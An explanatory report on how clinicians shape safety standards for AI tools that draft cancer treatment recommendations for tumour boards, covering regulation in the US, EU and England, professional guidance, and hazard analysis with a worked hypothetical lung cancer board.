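# How clinicians help set safety standards for AI decision support in cancer care

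## Cancer decisions, AI support and what a safety standard is

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists recommend treatment for individual cancer patients. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team meeting (MDT) and usually hold it weekly. Software can now do part of the preparation by marking suspicious areas on scans, summarising the patient's record, working out the stage of the tumour and drafting a treatment recommendation. Such software is called decision support because it gives a clinician information, a risk estimate or a recommendation, and the clinician makes the decision. A safety standard is a set of requirements that the software, and the way a hospital uses it, must meet before and during use on patients. Clinicians help write these standards because they can tell a harmless error in a draft from one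 that would take away a patient's chance of a cure.

### One patient's route to treatment

A family doctor urgently refers a hypothetical patient, a 67-year-old woman with a persistent cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray. Under official targets in England, the hospital should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of that referral and begin treatment within 62. According to LBC's *National Cancer Board reforms in drive to improve faltering outcomes*, hospitals met the 28-day target for 79.3% of patients in July 2026 and the 62-day target for 71.2%.

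Early on, a radiologist examines a CT scan to find and measure any mass and to check the lymph nodes in the chest. AI is already common at this step. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists and clinical oncologists, reports that 75% of radiology departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and that 58% use it to pick out features of interest on scans.

Next a doctor takes a tissue sample, and a pathologist identifies the type of cancer under the microscope. Software can also read images of the sample. A cancer researcher interviewed for Prospect's *The AI will see you now* (2026) described a program that cut the time needed to analyse cells from the food pipe by 60 per cent.

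Doctors use scans and pathology results to stage the cancer. They record the size and extent of the tumour, the lymph nodes it has entered and any spread to distant organs, then apply international rules to combine these three findings into a stage. The stage strongly influences whether surgeons can aim for a cure.

Some software also predicts how a patient will fare. Cancerworld, a magazine on cancer care, describes a prostate cancer test that combines digitised biopsy images with clinical data to predict whether a man will benefit from adding hormone therapy to his radiotherapy. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that forecast a patient's outcome from models that estimate how much more she would gain from one treatment than from another. A board cannot choose a treatment from a forecast of a poor outcome alone. In the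 gynaecological cancers the paper reviewed, most of the evidence for both kinds of model came from past records, often from a single hospital.

At the board, one member presents the case, the radiologist shows the scans, the pathologist explains the tissue findings and the group agrees on a recommendation. The patient does not attend. She hears the recommendation afterwards, in a consultation with her specialist, and they decide together what to do.

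Software that drafts the recommendation is older than today's language models. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) covers 31 studies comparing such systems, mainly with doctors' decisions. Of these, 23 concerned Watson for Oncology, which IBM built with oncologists from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". A British prototype called Lung Cancer Assistant combined guideline rules with estimated probabilities.

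An error early in this chain can carry through to later steps. If a summary leaves out an old scan that showed a spot on the liver, the staging software may assign too early a stage. The treatment draft will then follow the guideline for that stage, and nothing in the draft itself will look odd.

### Minutes per case

The most quoted figure for a board's workload comes from January 2017. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) covered 624 patient discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, and more than half lasted two minutes or less. On average, only three experts contributed to each. Later accounts omit the date and give a slightly harsher figure, that boards "often have less than two minutes" per patient.

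More recent evidence points the same way, though less precisely. *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) reports a survey of 1,455 staff who attend these meetings, carried out between May and July 2025. Respondents described a typical lung cancer meeting as 11 to 20 people discussing 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours, which allows between one and a half and nearly six minutes per patient. These are broad ranges that volunteers reported from memory, so they cannot show whether meetings have sped up or slowed down since 2017. However, 37% of respondents said they had too little time to discuss patients adequately. Missing information reduces that time further, with 44% reporting referral forms with too little information and 40% reporting pathology results that had not arrived.

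The shortage is the main argument for giving boards software that prepares cases, but it also limits how well anyone can check the software's work. A member with three minutes for the whole case has only seconds to check the draft, and even reviewers who aren't rushed miss errors.

Another remedy is to discuss fewer patients. In 2020 NHS England advised boards to concentrate on complex cases and let routine ones follow agreed protocols. Five years later only 46% of the College's respondents had heard of the advice, and 13% of those said their own meetings had fully implemented it. Yet choosing cases better was by far the respondents' most frequent suggestion for improvement, and one proposed an "80/20 rule" under which about 80% of patients would follow standard pathways. The King's Fund, a health policy think tank, has recommended a similar model, in which National Health Executive reports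 that boards would discuss complex or uncertain cases and oversee routine ones without talking through each. The College has promised new national guidance for spring 2027.

Staff were divided on AI. Of the 693 comments the College classified, 327 expressed openness to a trial, 281 uncertainty and 85 dislike. The most common worry was about basic digital equipment, which respondents wanted working before AI was introduced.

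### TrustedMDT

TrustedMDT, a system from the University of Oxford, is an example of the newest kind of support. It consists of three AI agents, programs that work through a task in several steps and can use other software as they go. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025), the first agent reads the patient's electronic record, including radiology, pathology and biomarker tests, and writes a short summary suited to the type of tumour. The second applies the international staging rules, and the third drafts a treatment recommendation. The recommendation is based on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the United States and the European Society for Medical Oncology, according to the project's page, *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*.

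Board members use the agents through Microsoft Teams, which the Oxford hospitals already use for their meetings. They can add information during the discussion and question the reasons for a recommendation. The system is built on a Microsoft product for coordinating medical agents. In Fierce Healthcare's launch coverage, *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI orchestrator, begins with cancer care*, a radiologist predicted that the product would cut tumour board review from hours to minutes, but the prediction came without any measurements.

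Andrew Soltan, the oncologist and engineer who leads the Oxford project, argues that the system's design makes it less likely to guess because it must reason through guidelines and check its work against the patient's history. This is a developer's expectation, which the pilot is meant to test. Microsoft has helped pay for the computing and data labelling. *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out a protocol with two phases. Phase I runs the system on anonymised cases and compares its output with experts' decisions and doctors' preferences. In phase II, clinicians use it in simulated meetings, and the researchers study how well it summarises, supports discussion and drafts plans. Neither phase gives a draft to a board that is deciding a real patient's treatment.

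No results seem to have been published. The project's page listed none in late August 2026, and Oxford University Hospitals' entry for the study, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*, gives none either. The university says further studies are needed before the tool can be called safe enough for clinical practice. Those studies will need a definition of "safe enough" that a simulated meeting cannot provide.

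### An invented lung cancer board

A hypothetical example, with invented figures, helps show what such a definition involves. A lung cancer board handles 1,000 cases a year, or about 20 a week. Its hospital is considering a tool that drafts a treatment recommendation for each case, as TrustedMDT does. The tool also marks each case for either full discussion or a standard plan, much as the King's Fund proposes that boards sort their patients.

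Triage could give complicated cases more time. In a 90-minute meeting, 20 cases get four and a half minutes each. If the "80/20 rule" held for this board, only four of them would need discussion, and each would get more than 22 minutes. The danger is that the tool sends a complicated case down the standard path with the other 16, and the patient misses the discussion that might have caught the mistake. The opposite error, sending a simple case to full discussion, takes up only a few minutes of the board's time.

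Safety engineers describe such dangers with a few ordinary words that they define strictly. A *hazard* is a situation that could lead to harm. If the tool drafts a recommendation for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, for a patient whose kidneys already work poorly, that draft is a hazard even if nobody acts on it. The *harm* is the kidney failure the patient may suffer if someone does. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare fatal error and a frequent trivial one can both deserve attention.

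Counting hazards gives a different result from counting harms. Suppose five of the invented board's 1,000 drafts in a year overlook poor kidney function, and clinicians stop four of them. The tool has produced five hazards, but only one patient has received a drug she should not have had, and it may not injure her. A developer could accurately report one case while a critic accurately reports five.

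An *acceptance criterion* is the part of a safety standard that a system passes or fails in testing. It is usually a number with a stated level of certainty. For example, testers might have to be 95% certain that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are seriously wrong.

### Three meanings of "standard"

People who ask for a safety standard often mean something other than a number. Some mean a principle, such as the one stated by the researcher interviewed in Prospect: "The human will be accountable; the AI will just be a tool." This principle settles who must answer for a mistake, but no test could show that a tool had failed it, and a hospital could follow it fully while its patients came to harm.

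Others mean a procedure, such as "two specialists check each draft". An auditor can verify that both specialists signed, but can't tell from the signatures how many errors they missed. At five minutes per specialist per draft, the invented board would spend about 167 hours a year on these checks, a good part of the time the tool was supposed to free.

The third meaning is a number, such as "fewer than 1 in 100 drafts seriously wrong". Unlike the first two, it is something a tool can fail. It combines a question of fact with a question of value, although it looks like a technical specification that could be left to engineers.

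The factual question is how often the tool errs. To answer it, someone has to check a fair sample of drafts and count the errors. Clinical experience is a poor substitute for this count. Suppose the tool gets 2 drafts in 100 seriously wrong, twice the limit, and its errors fall at random. A consultant who reads 50 drafts has a 36% chance of seeing no serious errors, and could then report in good faith that the tool is safe.

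The question of value is what rate of seriously wrong drafts is too high, and it can't be answered by sampling. A rate of 1 in 100 would mean ten such drafts a year on the invented board. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on facts, such as how many of the ten the clinicians would stop and how many mistakes the board makes without the tool. But two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the rate, because only one of them thinks longer discussions of the hardest cases justify a few extra errors in the simple ones.

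A standard could require only that the tool do no worse than the board does now. That limit can be measured, and it may be a sensible rule, but it is still a value judgement. It treats the present error rate as acceptable and has to assume how much one kind of error matters relative to another. Deciding which errors are serious takes a further judgement, such as whether a draft that fails to mention a suitable clinical trial should be counted with one that sends a patient with a failing heart to surgery.

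Clinicians' authority therefore differs for each part of the number. They are trained to judge whether a particular draft is wrong and what would follow if a doctor acted on it, and few others can. A well-drawn sample should outweigh even the most senior oncologist's impression of the overall error rate, though clinicians will have to check the sample. Clinicians also have a strong claim to a say in how much error to accept, because they know what the harms are like and will have to answer for them. But their own time and exposure to blame are at stake too, and the injury falls on the patient. One respondent to the College's survey complained that "MDTs miss one major component: the patient", or anyone to speak for the patient's objectives and priorities. If the invented board voted unanimously for 1 in 100, the hospital would know what its specialists would accept, but not how often the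 tool errs or whether patients would have chosen the same limit.

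## Who has the authority to set the standard

If the invented lung cancer board voted for a limit of 1 seriously wrong draft in 100, the vote would bind only the board's own members. The company that makes the tool decides how much risk to accept before selling it. Regulators decide whether the company may sell it, and the hospital decides whether to use it. Professional societies can only advise. None of the main texts behind these decisions in the United States, the European Union and England gives a tolerable error rate for a treatment draft. They require a company or hospital to choose a limit, or require that a clinician be able to catch the errors. In practice the manufacturer and the hospital set the limit, so clinicians who want to influence it have to do so through them.

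### The manufacturer's risk policy

ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019, sets out how makers of medical devices, including software, should manage risk. A company's top management must write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, one that reflects applicable regulations and takes account of the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. The company turns this policy into criteria for each product. It then estimates the risk of every hazardous situation it can identify, compares each risk with the criteria, and changes the design or adds safeguards where a risk is too high. If the company cannot practicably reduce a risk any further, it may still accept the risk when the medical benefit is greater.

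The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, as its scope clause makes explicit. This is reasonable because the standard covers thermometers, pacemakers and software, and no single limit could suit them all. The argument is weaker for a narrow group of products, such as tools that draft lung cancer treatment plans, because specialists could agree on a common limit for them. Without such an agreement, each manufacturer sets its own limit.

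Clinicians contribute to this process as experts on harm. If a tool drafts a recommendation of cisplatin for a patient with poor kidney function, engineers can estimate how often such drafts occur, but they need oncologists and pharmacists to judge how badly the drug might injure the patient and how likely someone is to notice before the first dose. ISO 14971 requires competent people for this work, so companies usually bring in clinicians as employees or advisers. These clinicians do not sign the policy. An oncologist on the company's panel may think 1 such draft in 1,000 is too many while management accepts 1 in 200. The standard does not require the company to publish either figure or tell customers about the disagreement.

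### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether the tool counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from that category, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in a guidance document. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 guidance as final. The agency issued one version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the later version. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can use it to see when the agency expects to regulate them.

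Software is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as genetic sequences.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as scan reports, individual test results and practice guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
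- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In the FDA guidance's cancer examples, a program can stay outside device law if it lists approved treatments after a clinician enters the result of an authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine which drugs work in some lung cancers. A program that measures or locates a suspected nodule on a scan is a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to revise, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software produces the findings from the image. A system that prepares cases for a tumour board could therefore have some parts that the FDA regulates as devices and others that it does not.

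The January revision relaxed one rule that matters for treatment drafts. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Whether only one option is appropriate is a clinical judgment. For a fit patient with a small tumour, surgeons might regard an operation as the only sensible plan, while a radiation oncologist would want radiotherapy on the list. A developer who programs the tool to show one answer in such cases is making a decision that the board used to make.

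The condition of independent review gives clinicians their main role. The FDA recommends that developers satisfy it by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or look wrong. A draft that recommends cisplatin would then display the kidney result it used, or warn that the record held none. An oncologist could see any problem without reconstructing the software's reasoning.

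A clinician also needs time to check the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets this condition, because a professional probably could not do so in time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from one condition to another without defining "time critical". Lung cancer treatment is rarely urgent in the ordinary sense, since a patient may wait days or weeks between the board meeting and the first treatment, but the board may have only three minutes to discuss the case. The agency's reason for excluding emergency software therefore applies to that meeting too. However, the exclusion depends on the developer's intended use, not on how a hospital runs its meetings, so only the hospital can make sure there is time for review.

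The way the invented tool sorts cases raises a similar difficulty. One of the FDA's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway, which the agency tolerates because a professional reviews the recommendation and acts on it. The invented tool marks about 800 of 1,000 cases a year for a standard plan. It is comparable to the FDA's example if a clinician reviews each mark, but if the hospital uses the marks to keep those cases away from clinicians, nobody performs the review that the exemption depends on.

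In its guidance, the FDA warns that clinicians' review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own assessment or the evidence should have led to a different answer. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook what the software did not mention. However, the agency asks for usability testing only "in some cases". It recommends that developers report the results of their validation studies, but sets no minimum result. An exempt tool can therefore reach hospitals without any regulator deciding how many of its drafts may be wrong. The developer and the hospital have to set that limit, and the individual clinician has to catch the errors it allows. The FDA may judge the evidence for tools that count as devices product by product, but its guidance sets no general limit for them either.

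### Article 14 and the postponed European rules

European legislators also rely on a human reviewer, but they do so for software that they regulate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A tumour board would therefore have to do more than put a consultant's name on a form. For example, a junior doctor who can see that a draft is wrong but is not allowed to change it would lack the necessary authority.

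The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions for use, and it allows only remaining risks that the maker judges acceptable. None of these provisions sets a figure. A company could declare that 97% of its drafts agree with expert opinion, which would be useful to a hospital, but the Act does not specify whether 97% is enough or which experts should provide the opinion.

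None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until the duties apply, makers of such tools answer mainly to existing device law, which requires them to reduce risks as far as possible and to show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

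Most decision support that qualifies as a device will fall within the high-risk rules when they start. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the test is whether device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, as it does for most medical AI. The Omnibus narrowed a different route into the high-risk category, through the definition of a "safety component". A feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. This change will help the maker of a scheduling feature, but it will not exempt a treatment-drafting tool that is itself a device.

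Legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail missing from the AI Act. A maker that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. But the standards organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on how companies manage quality, with the others still in development. Oncologists who want a say in those would have to join the drafting through their national standards bodies, which is slow, technical work with little connection to their clinical work.

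Article 14 may not apply to tumour boards in its present form, even in 2028. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law would go further by moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where its high-risk rules, including those on human oversight, would no longer apply to them directly. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* argues that the Commission would then have to recreate protections that the Act already contains. The association represents companies that test and certify products, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the rules, but its description of the legal effect matches the proposal.

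On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee took a position on the reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members supported removing duplicate requirements and wanted the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. They also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The committee's position is not law and the final text could differ, but if the position survives, hospitals would more visibly bear the duty to organise clinicians' review.

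The Omnibus has weakened a duty that affects the reviewers. Companies and organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. A hospital could meet the weaker duty with a training course and still have board members who do not know what kinds of error the tool makes.

### The hospital's clinical safety officer

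England gives a named clinician a formal part in the decision. Two NHS standards govern the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who approves the main safety documents. Thousands of people have trained for the role.

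Those documents include a plan for managing clinical risk, a hazard log and a safety case report, which sets out the argument that the product is safe enough to use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that records each hazard's discovery, risk assessment, control measures and later monitoring. Each change needs a version number or date. The invented tool's log would have a separate entry for the cisplatin hazard, listing the safeguards and whether they worked.

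The hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's conclusions alone. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* instructs it to confirm that the developer has met DCB0129, consider how staff will use the product, and carry out its own clinical risk assessment. This second assessment matters because an error limit that is reasonable at the manufacturer's test sites may be too loose at the hospital. Suppose the manufacturer accepts 10 seriously wrong drafts in every 1,000 because clinicians in its studies stopped eight of them and only two affected treatment. If the members of the invented board have less time and stop only five, then five patients a year receive the wrong treatment, even though the tool's error rate is the same.

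The standards leave the limit to each organisation, which writes its own criteria for acceptable risk into its plan. The safety officer approves these criteria. This gives a clinician a more direct say in how much error to accept than any other arrangement described here, but it depends heavily on one person. The officer may be a nurse, a pharmacist or a doctor from a different specialty, and may have dozens of systems to assess. An officer who has never treated lung cancer needs the board's help to judge how serious a missed brain scan would be. The officer also works for the hospital, whose managers may already have bought the tool and want it in use.

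The legal force of the standards is less certain than some official advice suggests. NHS England's guide for developers calls DCB0129 "legally required", but in its review of the standards, NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. This is a weaker duty, which allows a body to depart from a standard if it has good reason. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions of the standards to require software suppliers as well as hospitals to comply.

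NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards in 2025, with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the requirements to remain mandatory and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. Participants favoured stricter demands for riskier products and thought current enforcement too weak. A formal consultation has since closed, and NHS England has promised to publish its response and a proposed approach to revising the standards. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has also proposed a new framework in its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). For now, a hospital that wants to use a treatment-drafting tool has to adapt standards written in 2018, well before language models were offered to tumour boards.

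### Professional societies

Professional societies are the only bodies in which cancer clinicians largely write the text themselves. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its first recommendations on language models, *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (ELCAP), in October 2025. Between November 2024 and February 2025, twenty experts reviewed the literature and then used a Delphi process, in which panel members rate statements over several rounds until they reach a preset level of agreement. The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice* reports that the panel covered oncology, AI, biostatistics, digital health and ethics, included patient perspectives, and produced 23 statements.

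The panel divided language models by user. Some serve patients, such as chatbots that answer questions about side effects. Others serve clinicians, including decision support tools, and the rest run in the background of a hospital's records, for example to send alerts. The panel wanted patient-facing tools to operate within supervised care. For tools that serve clinicians, it asked for systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring, with human oversight throughout. It also warned that gaps in a patient's record can produce misleading output, the same danger that arises when a summary leaves out an old liver scan.

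These demands would rule out an untested tool, but they would not distinguish a tool that gets 1 draft in 100 seriously wrong from one that gets 5 wrong, since both could be validated and monitored. ESMO's experts may have had a good reason not to set a maximum error rate, because a rate that is acceptable for a summary would not be acceptable for a chemotherapy recommendation. But the hospital still has to decide which validation results would make it refuse the tool.

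ELCAP also excludes AI agents that can act on their own initiative. The panel considered only tools that assist clinicians under supervision, and Jakob Kather, one of its authors, said that autonomous systems would need separate guidance. TrustedMDT is hard to classify under this limit because it uses agents, but they only prepare material for clinicians to discuss, much as an assistive tool would. ELCAP's requirements for clinician-facing tools fit that use well enough, but they would fit poorly if a later version ordered a scan or moved a patient to a standard pathway without approval.

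In November 2025 ESMO also issued its Basic Requirements for AI-based Biomarkers (EBAI), which cover software that derives a biological marker from images or other patient data. The requirements are stricter the more the software differs from an established test. If the software only counts cells that pathologists already count, developers can compare the two counts. If it infers a known mutation from an ordinary tissue image, they can compare its results with those of the genetic test. A new marker that predicts how a patient will fare has no existing test for comparison, so developers need evidence from patients' outcomes. The requirements are strictest for markers meant to show who will benefit from a treatment, such as the prostate cancer test that guides the use of hormone therapy.

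EBAI is closer to a testable standard than ELCAP because it specifies what developers should compare their software with. How much disagreement to tolerate still depends on the marker and its use. If the software only selects patients for a genetic test, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test. If it replaces the genetic test, the same error could put a patient on a drug that cannot help her.

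The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six more general principles in 2024: transparency, informing patients and clinicians when AI is in use, equity and fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and keeping care centred on human contact. Under the accountability principle, developers should take responsibility for their models' decisions. Under the oversight principle, institutions should write their own AI policies. ASCO leaves it to the institutions to do the measuring and choose the limit.

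### Oncologists' confidence in their own checking

Regulators and professional societies assume that clinicians can recognise an unsuitable tool. Hantel and colleagues surveyed 204 American oncologists about this in 2022 and 2023 for *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Care* (2024). While 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI tools, only 27.9% were confident that they could identify a model built on unrepresentative data. At least 99 of the 204 therefore accepted the duty without being confident that they could identify such a model.

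The survey measured oncologists' confidence rather than their skill. Some of the confident ones may have overestimated their ability, and some of the doubtful ones might have done well with the right documents. Most respondents also answered before language models had become familiar in clinics. The finding still matters for the FDA's approach, because the agency wants developers to describe their data so that professionals can judge whether it represents their own patients, and most of these oncologists doubted that they could.

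Later surveys, including the Royal College of Radiologists' survey of cancer meetings, have covered clinicians' use of AI and attitudes to it more than their ability to spot a poor model. In November 2024 the American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 physicians across all specialties. About two-thirds used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, and 47% ranked stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust. Wider use may have made clinicians better at spotting a poor model, but these figures don't measure that. The preference for oversight suggests that many of these physicians would rather not be the main safeguard.

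Some of the checking belongs outside the meeting. Suppose a third of the invented board's patients are over 80, but only 10 of the 200 cases in the manufacturer's test involved patients of that age. Even if the tool made no serious errors in those 10, its true rate of serious errors in patients over 80 could be as high as about 1 in 4, at the usual 95% confidence level. A board member reading a plausible draft for an 84-year-old could not see this gap in the testing. The hospital's safety officer could find it before the first draft reached a meeting by comparing the manufacturer's test report with a breakdown of the board's patients. The officer could then require more test cases from older patients, or prevent the tool from being used for them until the manufacturer had supplied the evidence.

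## Listing how a recommendation could harm a patient

A safety officer can demand safeguards only against dangers that someone has identified. If the officer filled in the hazard log alone, it would omit dangers that only a lung surgeon or a chemotherapy nurse would recognise. The usual remedy is a hazard workshop, a series of meetings where people who know each part of the work list what could go wrong, judge how much each failure matters and agree on safeguards.

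Radiotherapy departments have published exercises of this kind since 2007. Their usual guide is *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It starts from the premise that serious errors in radiotherapy come far more often from flaws in how a department works than from faulty machines. A treatment-drafting tool could likewise run as intended and still do harm because the record it read was incomplete.

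### From the patient's record to the first dose

Workshop participants begin by writing down the tool's intended use. For the invented lung cancer board, this might be: "The tool drafts a recommendation for adults newly diagnosed with lung cancer, using this hospital's records, for board members to read before the weekly meeting." This statement doesn't cover a patient whose cancer has come back. If staff are likely to run the tool on her anyway, participants list that as the first hazard.

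Next the group maps the steps. The invented tool retrieves the record, summarises it, stages the tumour, drafts a recommendation and marks the case for discussion or a standard plan. Board members read the draft and agree on a plan, a specialist discusses it with the patient, and a doctor prescribes the treatment. Huq and colleagues warn that too much detail obscures how the steps connect and too little hides important steps. "Retrieves the record" is probably too coarse, since a scan from another hospital may be recorded only in a paper letter that the software never receives.

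At each step, the group asks what could fail, what might cause the failure and what would happen to the patient if nobody noticed. A summary that leaves out an old liver scan, for example, could lead to an operation that cannot cure the patient. Huq and colleagues assumed for this exercise that their department had no checks, because an existing check may be in the wrong place or may not work.

People can still cause failures in automated systems. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* concerns a prototype that plans radiotherapy almost entirely automatically, but a person still has to enter the prescription and the treatment targets. Earlier studies of such systems found that user error remained a major source of failure. On the invented board, a coordinator could attach the wrong patient's pathology report, and the tool would then draft a plan suited to that other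 patient's cancer.

Once the group has ranked the hazards, it gives each serious one a safeguard and names the person responsible for it.

### Who has to attend

Huq and colleagues recommend that the panel include every category of staff on the treatment team, from physicians and nurses to computer support and administration, but actual panels are narrower. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) examined 62 published analyses and found that physicists took part in 92%, physicians in 75%, and the staff who plan or deliver the radiation in 71%. Physicists carried out eight of the analyses without any other profession from their departments. The review's breakdown of participants has no category for patients.

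A tumour board's workshop needs someone from every specialty represented at its meetings. Without a surgeon, the group may not consider that the tool could draft a recommendation to remove a lung from a woman whose breathing tests rule out the operation. Without a pathologist, it may overlook the risk that the tool treats a provisional report as final, and without a radiologist, the risk that the tool mistakes an old scar for a new tumour. An oncologist knows which treatments depend on a test result that often arrives late.

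Other people know about hazards that the doctors would miss. A pharmacist knows which of a patient's other medicines make cisplatin more dangerous. A specialist nurse learns after the meeting that a patient cannot travel to hospital every weekday for six weeks. A data engineer may be the only person who knows that someone has to update the tool's copy of the guidelines by hand. A patient can also dispute what counts as a minor harm. An oncologist might give numb fingertips a low severity score that a patient who sews for a living would reject.

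The balance of professions on the panel also matters. In *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow*, eight physicists, three dosimetrists, two physicians and one therapist scored each failure separately, and the team ranked the failures by average and median scores. If all eight physicists gave a failure the same score, that score was the median, whatever the other six gave. The panel in *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* was more even, with two to four people from different levels of each group and one observer who was not a clinician. Junior staff are worth including because they often know which steps people skip on a busy day.

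Only a third of the analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed reported a facilitator, someone who knows the method and guides the others through it. Many departments could benefit from one. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* cites a German survey in which 80% of responding institutions rated their knowledge of risk management as "satisfying" or worse.

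Listing, scoring and analysing possible failures can take years. For *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario met about once a month for roughly three years to do this for 63 failures. A board would do better to follow the task group's advice and start small, perhaps with drug recommendations alone.

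### Severity, occurrence and detectability

Most radiotherapy teams rank their lists by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a technique that began in the military and industry. A failure mode is one particular way in which a step can go wrong. The panel gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity runs from 1 for no effect, through 4 for a suboptimal treatment plan, to 10 for a catastrophe.
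- Occurrence runs from 1, for a failure in about 0.01% of cases, to 10, for one in more than 5%.
- Detectability runs from 1, when about 0.01% of the failures escape notice, to 10, when more than 20% do. A high score therefore means that a failure is hard to detect.

Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the panel deals with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the invented board's workshop scores three hazards, assuming that the only check is members reading each draft. The first is the cisplatin error, a missed contraindication. As before, the tool makes this error five times a year and the board misses one of the five. A rate of 5 in 1,000 scores 7 for occurrence, and a one-in-five chance of being missed scores 9 for detectability. The group gives kidney failure a severity of 9.

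The second hazard is an outdated guideline. A professional society now recommends a drug after surgery for some patients, but the tool still uses last year's version of the guideline. Thirty drafts a year leave the drug out, and members miss the omission in three of them.

The group cannot agree on how severe the third failure is, a draft that omits a trial or test. The oncologist scores it 7, thinking of a missing EGFR test, without which a patient may never receive the drug most likely to work. The surgeon scores it 4, thinking of a trial the patient might have declined anyway. The Ontario physicists had similar trouble, and their scores moved closer together after they rewrote vague failures as concrete scenarios. The workshop does the same and lists the missing trial separately from the missing test. Fifteen drafts a year omit the EGFR test, and members fail to notice the omission in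 six of them.

| Invented hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product | Patients affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin despite poor kidney function | 9 | 7 | 9 | 567 | 1 |
| Drug missing because of an outdated guideline | 7 | 9 | 7 | 441 | 3 |
| EGFR test left out | 7 | 8 | 10 | 560 | 6 |

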